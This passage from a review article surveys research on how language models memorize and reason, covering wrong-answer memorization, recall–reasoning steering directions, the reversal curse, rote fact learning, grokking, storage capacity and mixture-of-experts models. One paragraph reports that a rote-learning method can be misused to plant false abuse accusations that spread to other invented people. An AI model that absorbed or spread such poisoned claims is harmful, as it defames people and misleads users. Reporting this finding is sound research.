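The researchers compared the final model with a copy saved at step 1,000, which still added these sums correctly. In that copy, the neuron that mattered most for this example was strongly active when a sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, and its activation on this sum was 2.07. In the final model, the neuron responded to roughly the same ranges, but its activation on this sum was 0.18. This weaker activation helped the model answer 6 instead of 7.

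The model keeps its general way of adding but changes how a few neurons respond to particular sums. Du and colleagues call these small exceptions "outlier heuristics". When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a sum whose wrong answer the model had memorized, the model almost always wrote the remaining digits correctly.

They then replaced the final model's neuron activations, one layer at a time, with those from the earlier copy. Doing this in the upper layers sharply reduced the model's preference for the wrong answers, while accuracy on unseen sums was 100%. The memorized answers depended on the model's method for adding, which worked without them.

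### Finding the circuits

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a task. Edges are the connections between the network's attention heads and MLP blocks. Du and colleagues used edge attribution patching to look for the edges needed to answer unseen questions and those needed to recall wrong answers.

The method compares two prompts, such as a question about Adam and one about someone else. For each edge, it estimates how much the score of Adam's answer would change if the edge carried the information from the other prompt:

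effect of an edge ≈ (change in the information it carries) · (gradient of the answer's score)

For example, if an edge carries a single number that changes by 0.5, and each unit of change raises the score by 4, the estimated effect is 2. This shortcut scores all the edges at once, so the researchers don't have to test them individually. They then keep the most important edges and check how well these reproduce the full model's behavior:

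faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with the other prompt) ÷ (score with the full model − score with the other prompt)

If the answer scores 10 in the full model, 2 with the other prompt, and 9.92 in the circuit, faithfulness is (9.92 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 99%.

The circuits for reasoning and memorization overlapped heavily at every level of faithfulness from 90% to 99%, and the reasoning circuit was often entirely inside the memorization circuit. For addition, this overlap means less, because the memorization circuit included a very large share of all the edges and would have contained most of any other circuit. Two tasks can also use the same edge to carry different information.

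In a more direct test, the researchers removed an intermediate result. To answer the question about Adam's mentor correctly, a model first has to identify Drew, but it could recall a memorized wrong answer by associating that answer with the words of the question. The researchers found the directions in the residual stream that identified Drew, removed them, and repeated this until a classifier could identify the intermediate person less than 10% of the time. The model then gave the memorized wrong answers much lower probability, especially when the researchers did this at layer 2. The probability of correct answers to unseen questions fell even more.

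Memorization seems to use many clues at once. In the addition model, switching off the heads that read the leading digits badly hurt performance on unseen sums and did less damage to recall of memorized answers. Switching off the heads that read the second digits hurt recall about as much but had little effect on unseen sums. This makes sense because the first digit of the answer depends mostly on the leading digits, while recognizing a particular sum requires the other digits too.

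### When wrong answers come first

The order Du and colleagues observed doesn't always hold. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic that wraps around at 113, as a clock does at 12, so that 100 + 20 = 7. At the start of training, the networks learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. Liu and Lu suggest this happened because they used all the training data for each weight update, which can give each wrong answer a stronger effect.

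They also used far more wrong answers, up to 80%. A network can still discover the rule from such data because the wrong answers are random. At 80%, the correct answer to any given sum has a 20% chance of appearing, while each of the 112 wrong ones has a chance of about 0.7%. The networks did learn the rule, but memorizing so many mistakes kept it from showing in their outputs.

A neuron's weights form a wave across the numbers from 0 to 112, so Liu and Lu recovered the rule by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron. This raised accuracy on unseen sums to nearly 100%, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Deleting all but the most important neurons helped much less, so the rule and the mistakes must have shared many neurons.

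*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of similar arithmetic, identified and removed neurons that memorized wrong answers, which improved accuracy on correctly labeled sums. How cleanly memorization can be separated from the correct solution may therefore depend on the task, the training method and the share of wrong answers. Liu and Lu's frequency filter also requires knowing what a correct solution looks like, which researchers rarely know for ordinary language.

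### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their reasoning questions included GSM8K, and their recall questions included PopQA, which tests facts about people, places and other subjects. They also used scores from GPT-4o to divide MMLU-Pro into reasoning and recall questions.

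At each layer, they recorded the residual stream h at the end of the question and calculated

r = average h for reasoning questions − average h for recall questions

If the averages were (5, 2) for reasoning and (1, 2) for recall, r would be (4, 0), and only the first number would separate the two groups. In all four model families, this direction separated most of the reasoning questions from the recall questions. The researchers then changed the models' activity while they answered:

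new h = h + α × r

A positive α makes the model's activity more like its activity on reasoning questions, and a negative α makes it more like its activity on recall questions. Hong and colleagues used positive values for reasoning tests and negative values for recall tests, and chose the size of α using separate validation questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the change.

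| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

The gains on PopQA and GSM8K were mostly small. OLMo 2 7B's GSM8K score is also strangely low compared with the 67.5% that Merullo and colleagues measured for a model of the same name and size. The test setup may have kept the model from showing much of its ability, in which case some of the gains in the table could come from better-formatted answers.

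GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Pushing the models toward recall lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push raised GSM8K accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized some of the original problems.

They also selected 184 questions that Llama had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction didn't match GPT-4o's score. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher. Llama wrongly divided the speed by four, but after a push toward recall it correctly answered that the speed stays the same. Accuracy on the 184 questions rose from 0 to 21%. But it could only rise, because Llama had missed all of them, and random guessing among ten options would give about 10%.

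### What the direction measures

The direction may partly detect mathematics. GPT-4o scored the MMLU-Pro questions under instructions to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages, and questions scoring above 0.5 counted as reasoning.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested this kind of direction in the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, using 400 math and trivia questions of similar length. A single direction separated the math questions from the trivia questions with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 96%. The two groups can therefore be separated without any information about how the model will answer.

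Nabi also compared the original model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. A direction still separated the groups almost perfectly in the trained version, but it differed considerably from the original direction. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.45, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

Such a direction can still be useful. Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used one to decide which varied solutions to reward during reinforcement learning. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved 83.0% of 500 competition math problems, compared with 77.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 79.3% with a method that rewarded variety without using the direction.

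But better scores don't prove that a direction represents reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that simple wording changes can also raise scores on reasoning benchmarks. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that a direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct may not be the best one for changing the model's behavior.

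### Shared circuits and separate directions

Du's and Hong's results are compatible, because a direction can indicate what kind of question a model has received even if the same heads and neurons process both kinds. For example, the direction might make some heads contribute more on math questions than on trivia.

The two studies also examine different kinds of memorization. Du and colleagues' models memorized wrong answers to problems they could otherwise solve, and nothing in the prompt distinguished those problems from the rest. Hong and colleagues mostly tested recall of true facts, such as a person's occupation, that a model can't work out by reasoning. Recalling an occupation is unlikely to involve the model's method for adding.

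In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) found more separation between recalling facts and reasoning. They identified parts of Qwen2.5-7B that were more active on one kind of question than on the other, then disabled them. Disabling the recall parts lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning parts lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. If this holds up, it would support Karpathy's hope of removing facts while keeping the ability to reason. But the study used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is at most four or five questions.

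### From small models to large ones

Du and colleagues found the same order of computation in a model they trained from scratch on addition, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 design. The model computed the correct first digit in early layers and replaced it with the memorized one in later layers. They didn't test whether this also happens in models that have already learned arithmetic from ordinary text, or in models that write out their reasoning.

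A similar pattern appears in pretrained models that make mistakes they haven't memorized. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined models that miscounted repeated words. In Llama 3.2 3B, a simple classifier could read the count almost perfectly from the early and middle layers. The three models that failed didn't settle on a wrong answer until 85 to 93% of the way through their layers. So late layers in larger models can override a correct result, but this doesn't show that these models recall memorized answers in the same way.

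Models memorize passages differently from wrong sums. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. By step 10,000, when its basic grammar first leveled off, the 1-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages it would later recite. It was learning the passages alongside the grammar, or even before it. One likely reason is that an ordinary English passage follows the patterns a model is learning, while a wrong sum contradicts them.

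Eichin and colleagues could also stop recitation by setting a tiny share of the model's weights to zero. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. The smaller weight deletions raised the loss on other passages by less than 0.1, or at most about a 10% increase in perplexity. This looks like a cleaner separation than the curvature edit achieved, but the researchers chose the weights using the same small sample of passages they tested. They also didn't test whether the edited models could still reason.

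## Facts learned by rote and questions that combine or reverse them

Memorizing a true fact doesn't ensure that a model can use it. In September 2023, two research groups independently reported that models could learn a fact in one form and then fail to answer simple questions that put it in a different form.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another 30 put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from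 the largest GPT-3 model.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The model hadn't learned even a weak version of the reversed fact. When given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Using larger models, other settings or a bigger dataset made no difference.

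When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt instead of training on it, models could reverse it easily, so the failure came from how training stored the fact, not from an inability to follow the logic. They suggest that training on "A is B" changes the weights so that A leads to B, but that nothing in that step rewards a link from B back to A.

In another test, on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the child of each parent in the 1,573 pairs it had got right, it succeeded on only 33%. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, in which Cruise probably appears far more often than Pfeiffer.

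Those GPT-4 scores are now out of date. Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model that learns partly by filling gaps in text. GLM got about 80% on a reversal test where Llama got 0%, and a modified kind of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got far better results on reversed questions. But ordinary fine-tuning still produced the failure in the 2025 rote-learning experiments described below.

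### Biographies a model can recite but not use

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether models answer questions by using what they have read or by remembering similar questions. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half.

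With one biography per person, the models learned to predict the facts in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Going through the text up to 1,350 times didn't help, and neither did a larger model. More than half of that 9.7% came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. Changing the biographies made a huge difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers (%) |
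|---|---|
| One version | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the model's activations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one version of each person's biography, a classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, so a question containing only Anya's name didn't supply enough of that text. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled versions, the classifiers identified all six facts almost perfectly before any of them had appeared.

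These models had memorized the documents without learning the facts in a usable form, the reverse of what often happened in *FictionalQA*.

When some people had varied biographies, the model also got better at answering questions about people with only one. Adding questions about half of the people to pretraining raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with a single biography per person. In that case, the model first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them to the biographies.

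### Simple operations on stored facts

Even a fact that a model can recall on request may be hard to use for anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in the next part of *Physics of Language Models*, took models that could recall nearly everyone's birth date and major and fine-tuned them to judge whether a person was born in an even month, which of two people was born in a later month, and which of two people had the "luckier" major, according to an arbitrary ranking of 100 subjects. The table shows accuracy on people left out of this fine-tuning when the model had to answer at once and when it first wrote down the facts it needed.

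| Task | People in training | Guessing | Direct answer | Facts written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even month | 10,000 | 50.0 | 75.9 | 94.2 |
| Even month | 50,000 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Later month | 50,000 | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Luckier major | 50,000 | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |

The models needed 10,000 people to reach 76% accuracy, which is very inefficient when there are only 12 months to sort into odd and even. Practice at writing the facts first didn't help them when they had to answer directly. But the problem is much less serious for models that reason in writing before they answer, as many now do.

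Identifying a person from their details was harder still. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name, unless the training biographies put some of the facts before the name. GPT-4 had a similar problem with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the book, it could produce the next one 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

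### Memorizing facts with a meaningless token

These results suggest that rote learning teaches facts poorly, but Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that it can work well if a little meaningful training follows it. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, and saw improvements in all eight models they tested, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters.

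One of their invented facts is that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross. In the first phase, the model memorizes 100 mother-child pairs by training on strings like "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X stands for a new, meaningless token. Afterwards, it gives "Cody Ross" a high probability after "Gene Finley X", but almost none after "Gene Finley" alone.

In the second phase, the model trains on an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of the 100 pairs. If the model has learned that X means "mother", it should also be able to answer this kind of question for the other 50 pairs.

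Wu and colleagues found that it mostly could, using five kinds of fact, including who wrote a book and which city is a country's capital. After a single pass through the second phase, the average probability of the right answer for facts left out of that phase rose from 18% to 79%. With wordings the model hadn't trained on, the probability rose from about zero to 17%. Accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% after rote learning alone to 76%, but this is a more forgiving measure, because an answer counts as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

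The model's internal activity also changed as one would expect if X had acquired a meaning. The average cosine similarity between prompts containing X and new wordings of the question rose from 0.58 to 0.71, while it stayed at 0.50 for unrelated prompts. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although both phases had used only English prompts.

### How much rote training helps

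The researchers then varied the number of passes in the first phase. The second phase was always one pass over 50 facts in one wording. This table shows the results, as percentages, for 100 facts about authors.

| Rote passes | Recall using X | Accuracy on new wordings | Probability of the right answer, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 35 | 8 |
| 6 | 100 | 89 | 41 |
| 10 | 100 | 98 | 62 |
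| 20 | 100 | 98 | 69 |

Most of the improvement came between three and six passes, as expected, since the model still couldn't recall half of the facts after three. Recall was perfect after six passes, but further repetition still made the model more likely to answer differently worded questions correctly. After ten or more rote passes, even a second phase with just one fact and one wording gave about 75% accuracy.

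The format is one likely reason why 1,350 passes over the biographies achieved so little by comparison. In Wu and colleagues' training text, only X separates the name from the answer, so the model has no birth date or university to attach the answer to. Their models had also already learned from ordinary text how people ask about mothers and authors, while Allen-Zhu and Li's were trained from scratch.

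Varied wording still helped. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the facts reached about 55% accuracy with one wording and 91% with ten. After rote learning, the model reached 89% when only ten facts of each kind appeared in ten wordings, with about half as much training text. Rote learning therefore removed the need to vary the wording of most facts, much as varied biographies of some people had helped the model with the others.

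### Reversed and two-hop questions after rote learning

To test reversal, Wu and colleagues had the model memorize 100 pairs in which A is the mother of B. They then trained it on the reversed statement, "B is the child of A", for 50 of those pairs and tested it on the other 50. Accuracy rose from 0 to 26%, and more rote passes gave better results. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 1%.

The 26% score is only 13 of 50 pairs, and the model had seen many reversed examples, so it didn't learn to reverse facts without help. But Berglund and colleagues had also included facts in both orders, and their models still got almost nothing right. When the fact was in the prompt, accuracy was 100%.

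The two-hop test combined two facts: A is the mother of B, and B studied at C. The model had to say where A's child studied. It first memorized the facts about mothers for 0 to 20 passes, then trained on both kinds of fact for 15 more. Accuracy was 14% with 0, 5, 10 or 15 rote passes and 36% with 20. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 8% without rote learning to 16% after 15 passes, but didn't improve at 20.

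Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that memorized facts support reasoning, but they call the reasoning results preliminary. The benefit appears only in the last row and on only one of two measures, so it could be an accident of one training run. It may also come from extra practice rather than rote learning, because the model with 20 rote passes had seen the facts about mothers 35 times in total, while the model with none had seen them 15 times. With both facts in the prompt, the model got 95%.

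### Two-hop reasoning long after memorization

Much longer training can produce far better results. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. The facts had the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The model also trained on many conclusions that combined two facts, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964", and had to produce the last item (here, "1964") without writing down any steps.

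The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop training examples, so the model saw those facts only on their own. They could then test the model both on new combinations of facts it had seen in other combinations and on combinations of facts it had only seen alone.

Wang and colleagues trained a model that had memorized over 99% of its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of facts had not exceeded 9.2%. When they continued training for about 50 times as many steps, accuracy approached 100%, a long-delayed improvement known as grokking. On combinations of facts that the model had only seen alone, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

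The researchers looked inside the model and found a likely explanation. At first, the model seemed to store each two-hop conclusion separately, going straight from "Barack", "wife" and "born" to "1964". During the long training, it developed a different method, in which the lower layers looked up Barack's wife and the upper layers then looked up Michelle's birth year.

The second method needs much less storage. If F is the number of facts used in combinations and φ is the number of two-hop training examples per fact, then

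separate storage = F + φF

lookup in two steps ≤ 2F

The main experiment had 38,000 facts (F) and 7.2 examples per fact (φ), so storing everything separately would take about 312,000 items, while the two-step method would take at most 76,000. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favors simpler solutions. The change happened sooner with stronger weight decay or a higher φ. With 18 examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished memorizing the training data.

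That last result may help explain why Du and colleagues' small models learned to answer multi-hop questions before they memorized the wrong answers. Whether reasoning comes before or after memorization depends at least partly on how many combinations the training data contain.

The need to store facts twice (2F) also explains why the model fails on facts that appeared only alone in training. The model needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it in the second step, but nothing in training pushes it to make that copy if the fact never appears as a second step. This kind of reasoning therefore requires memorized facts stored in the right layers.

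Comparison questions don't have this problem. When the model had to say which of two entities was older, it looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in higher layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. After grokking, it could also compare entities whose ages it had seen only as separate facts.

Wang and colleagues also built a harder comparison task, in which the model had to infer the answer from a chain of other comparisons. Their small grokked model scored 99.3%, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 11% and 37% with thousands of relevant facts in the prompt. Guessing would give 33%. The test favored the small model, which had trained extensively on exactly these facts, and the two large models are now more than two years old.

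### Is the long training necessary?

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-hop experiment with models that use the same weights in every layer. These models don't need a second copy of each fact, and after about a million training steps they learned to combine facts they had only seen alone. When the researchers added training examples that used each of those facts in both the first and the second hop, the models reached the same solution within 300,000 steps. Grokking can therefore make up for missing examples, but adding the examples takes less training.

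A model could score well on the test without having learned the two-step method. When the added examples used the facts only in the second step, accuracy still rose late in training, as in grokking, but the intermediate entity no longer appeared in the middle layers. These models couldn't combine new facts with old ones.

Even the models that had learned to combine facts had trouble doing so with 2,000 new ones. They could often answer a two-hop question at once when the new fact came first, such as whom someone had married. When the new fact came second, they found the right intermediate entity but failed to retrieve the new fact about it.

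### How new facts affect what a model already knows

Teaching a model new facts can also make it less accurate about others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models on closed-book questions and varied how many of the answers were new to the model. The models learned the new facts more slowly than examples that matched what they already knew, and their tendency to give false answers rose linearly as they learned the new facts. Stopping training early should therefore limit the damage, but the model would then miss most of the new facts.

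*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations for this from earlier studies. When a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it may imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. Learning a new fact can also make the answer more probable in unrelated contexts.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on artificial biographies to study how the problem develops. The models first learned which answers were common, such as the most frequent universities. Their accuracy then stopped improving for a while before they learned facts about particular people. This pause grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models were learning to direct attention to the person's name during the pause, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied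 attention patterns from a model that had already learned to do this.

As soon as the models learned facts about particular people, they also began to give false, overconfident answers about people they had never seen. Fine-tuning the models on new people quickly damaged what they had stored about the earlier ones.

The rote-learning method also has drawbacks. The Qwen model's MMLU score fell from 39% to 33% after the first phase, then recovered to 40 or 41% after the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training preserves unrelated knowledge, but their results are mixed. At one learning rate that taught the new facts well, accuracy on ten unrelated kinds of fact rose from 17% to 26% when the model answered freely, but fell from 71% to 55% on multiple-choice questions.

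They also showed that someone could misuse the method. After the model had memorized 100 mother-child pairs, they trained it on statements that the mother in 50 of those pairs was abusing her child. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still answering ordinary questions about who was whose mother.

### Adding facts one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B one after another, as a model that keeps learning after its release would have to learn them. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, the model trained either on the same statement in two formats or on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

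One test question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the conclusion that it would melt, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only restated the fact from training. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the model could often state the fact without applying it. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement didn't improve the model's ability to apply facts.

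The difference was even larger after the model had learned all 20 facts. It correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when it had learned every fact from repeated statements, and 46% when it had learned them from varied examples.

Repetitive training seems to harm mainly the facts a model already has. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, choosing repetitive or varied examples separately for the first fact and for the later ones. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by about 38 points. Using them for the first fact itself made no clear difference.

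Part of this may be due to the size of the weight changes rather than to variety. Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes usually cause more forgetting. The researchers didn't control for the size of the changes.

The model retained some trace of the forgotten facts. When it had learned a fact from repeated statements but could no longer use it to answer any test question, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. In more than two-thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a fact it had learned later. This suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones, though the researchers didn't show that the older facts could be recovered.

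Teaching facts through varied examples didn't prevent the model from getting worse at other tasks. After the model was taught 20 facts this way, its average score on 100 unrelated questions, drawn mostly from GSM8K and MMLU, fell from 81% to 62%. Its ability to apply a fact given in the prompt also declined, from 83% to 74%.

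## How model size, added experts and repeated data affect recall and reasoning

If stored facts and passages compete with reasoning for space in a model's weights, the harm to reasoning should depend on how full the model is. Storing more text could then hurt a small model a lot and a large one not at all. To test this, researchers have estimated how much a model can store, then varied its size, the share of its weights used for each token, and how often the same text appears in its training data.

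### How much a model can store

In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts fit into a model. They used the same kind of invented biographies as in their earlier experiments, but for up to 20 million people. A fact counts for more bits if it has more possible values. For example, one of 300 universities is worth log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. For a person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer,

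bits per person = log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6

where each number is how many values that fact could take (there were 67,200 possible birth dates). If a model is still unsure of a fact after training, the researchers subtract the remaining uncertainty.

Models with up to half a billion weights stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each hardly reduced the amount stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than half.

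Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possible ones, so each token was worth 11 bits and each string 704. They calculated

bits memorized = bits in the strings − bits still needed to write the strings down with the model's help

As they added strings, this total rose and then stopped at about 3.6 bits per weight.

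The higher estimate is closer to raw storage, and the lower one to usable knowledge. The higher estimate is based on random strings, in which every bit is arbitrary, and it counts the bits a model can predict even if predicting them is useless for anything else. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the content of the facts, not the sentences around them, and they confirmed that models could use most of these facts to answer questions after fine-tuning.

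By these estimates, a model with one billion weights could hold 2 billion bits of facts (250 megabytes), enough for about 42 million of the invented people, or 21 million if each fact appeared only 100 times in training. It could instead hold 3.6 billion bits of random text (450 megabytes), or about 5 million strings. The estimate for random text is a big extrapolation, because the models that Morris and colleagues filled with random strings had at most 20 million weights.

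Estimates of how large a model must be to memorize real facts vary enormously. Judging from word counts, Allen-Zhu and Li think a 7-billion-weight model could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

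Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. The models did worse on new text as the amount of training text approached their capacity, then better once there was too much text to store. They suggest that a model that can't store every text separately has to reuse what the texts have in common. Commercial models train on far more text than they can store. A model with a billion weights could store about 330 million random tokens, and somewhat more ordinary text because it is easier to predict, but usually trains on 20 billion tokens or more.

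### Tiny models trained on sums and capitals

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) also started from the idea that a shortage of space leads to generalization. They trained four models from scratch on single-digit addition and subtraction, on 50 facts such as "Capital of X is Y", and on both together. The arithmetic data left out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they tested each of these four problems ten times. The model sizes are for the arithmetic-only versions, and the other versions were slightly larger.

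| Weights | Left-out problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Left-out problems, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 5,260 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| 19,940 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10.6 million | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only the smallest model solved the left-out problems, and it was the only one that couldn't learn the capitals. Barron and White conclude that small models have to learn the rule because they can't memorize the examples, while larger models memorize and never find the rule. Training the largest arithmetic model for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 made no difference.

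The experiment is too small to support such a general conclusion. The smallest model's perfect score covers only four problems, and the researchers reported each model at its best point in training, as judged by a test that included those problems. The model also hadn't learned to add in general, since on problems with numbers up to 19 it got none of the additions right and fewer than 5% of the subtractions.

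It's also doubtful that the smallest model lacked space for the answers. The training data contained 196 problems, and each operation has only 19 possible answers, so storing them all takes about 196 × log₂ 19 ≈ 830 bits. That is less than 0.6 bits per weight, well below both capacity estimates, although nobody has measured capacity in a model this small.

The results of training on both tasks don't show that learning facts impairs reasoning. The three larger models failed the problems left out of training even when they had no facts to learn. The smallest model did get worse when it also had to learn facts, but its accuracy on all additions fell to 31%, so it couldn't even reproduce the sums it had trained on.

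Du and colleagues' larger addition models, described earlier, solved nearly all unseen four-digit sums after training on 40,000 examples. Training on only 196 examples pushes a model much less toward learning a rule, whatever its size.

### Adding storage without adding computation

Making a model larger normally gives it both more room for facts and more computation for each token. A mixture-of-experts model separates the two. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every MLP block processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each block with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token. Only the k highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs:

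output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the number that multiplies that output in the sum. With 64 experts and k = 2, the layer stores 32 times as many expert weights as it uses for any one token. Researchers call the weights used for a token the active weights. Most leading models now use this design.

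*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared dense and mixture-of-experts models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the researchers measured the largest phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers that each model could memorize and recall with at least 90% accuracy. That size depended on the model's total number of weights, however few were active. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active weights did better than a dense model with ten times as many.

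In the second task, a model had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. It trained on a million networks and was tested on 1,000 new ones. Accuracy mostly followed the number of active weights, and adding experts helped little.

Jelassi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for this difference. Suppose a one-layer model has to determine whether any point connects directly to both A and B. Attention first collects information about A's and B's connections into one list of numbers, which an expert then processes. If the list is too short to hold that information, no number of experts can recover what is missing. A dense model with a longer list can solve the problem.

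For memorizing n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, the result is the opposite. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

active weights in a dense model ≥ n

active weights with experts ≈ √(n × m)

where m is the length of the list. With a million labels and m = 100, a dense model needs about a million active weights, while a model with 100 experts needs about 10,000, because each expert only has to store its own share of the labels. Both proofs are for a single layer. Real models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the first proof doesn't set a limit on what they can do.

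### Does reasoning level off or get worse?

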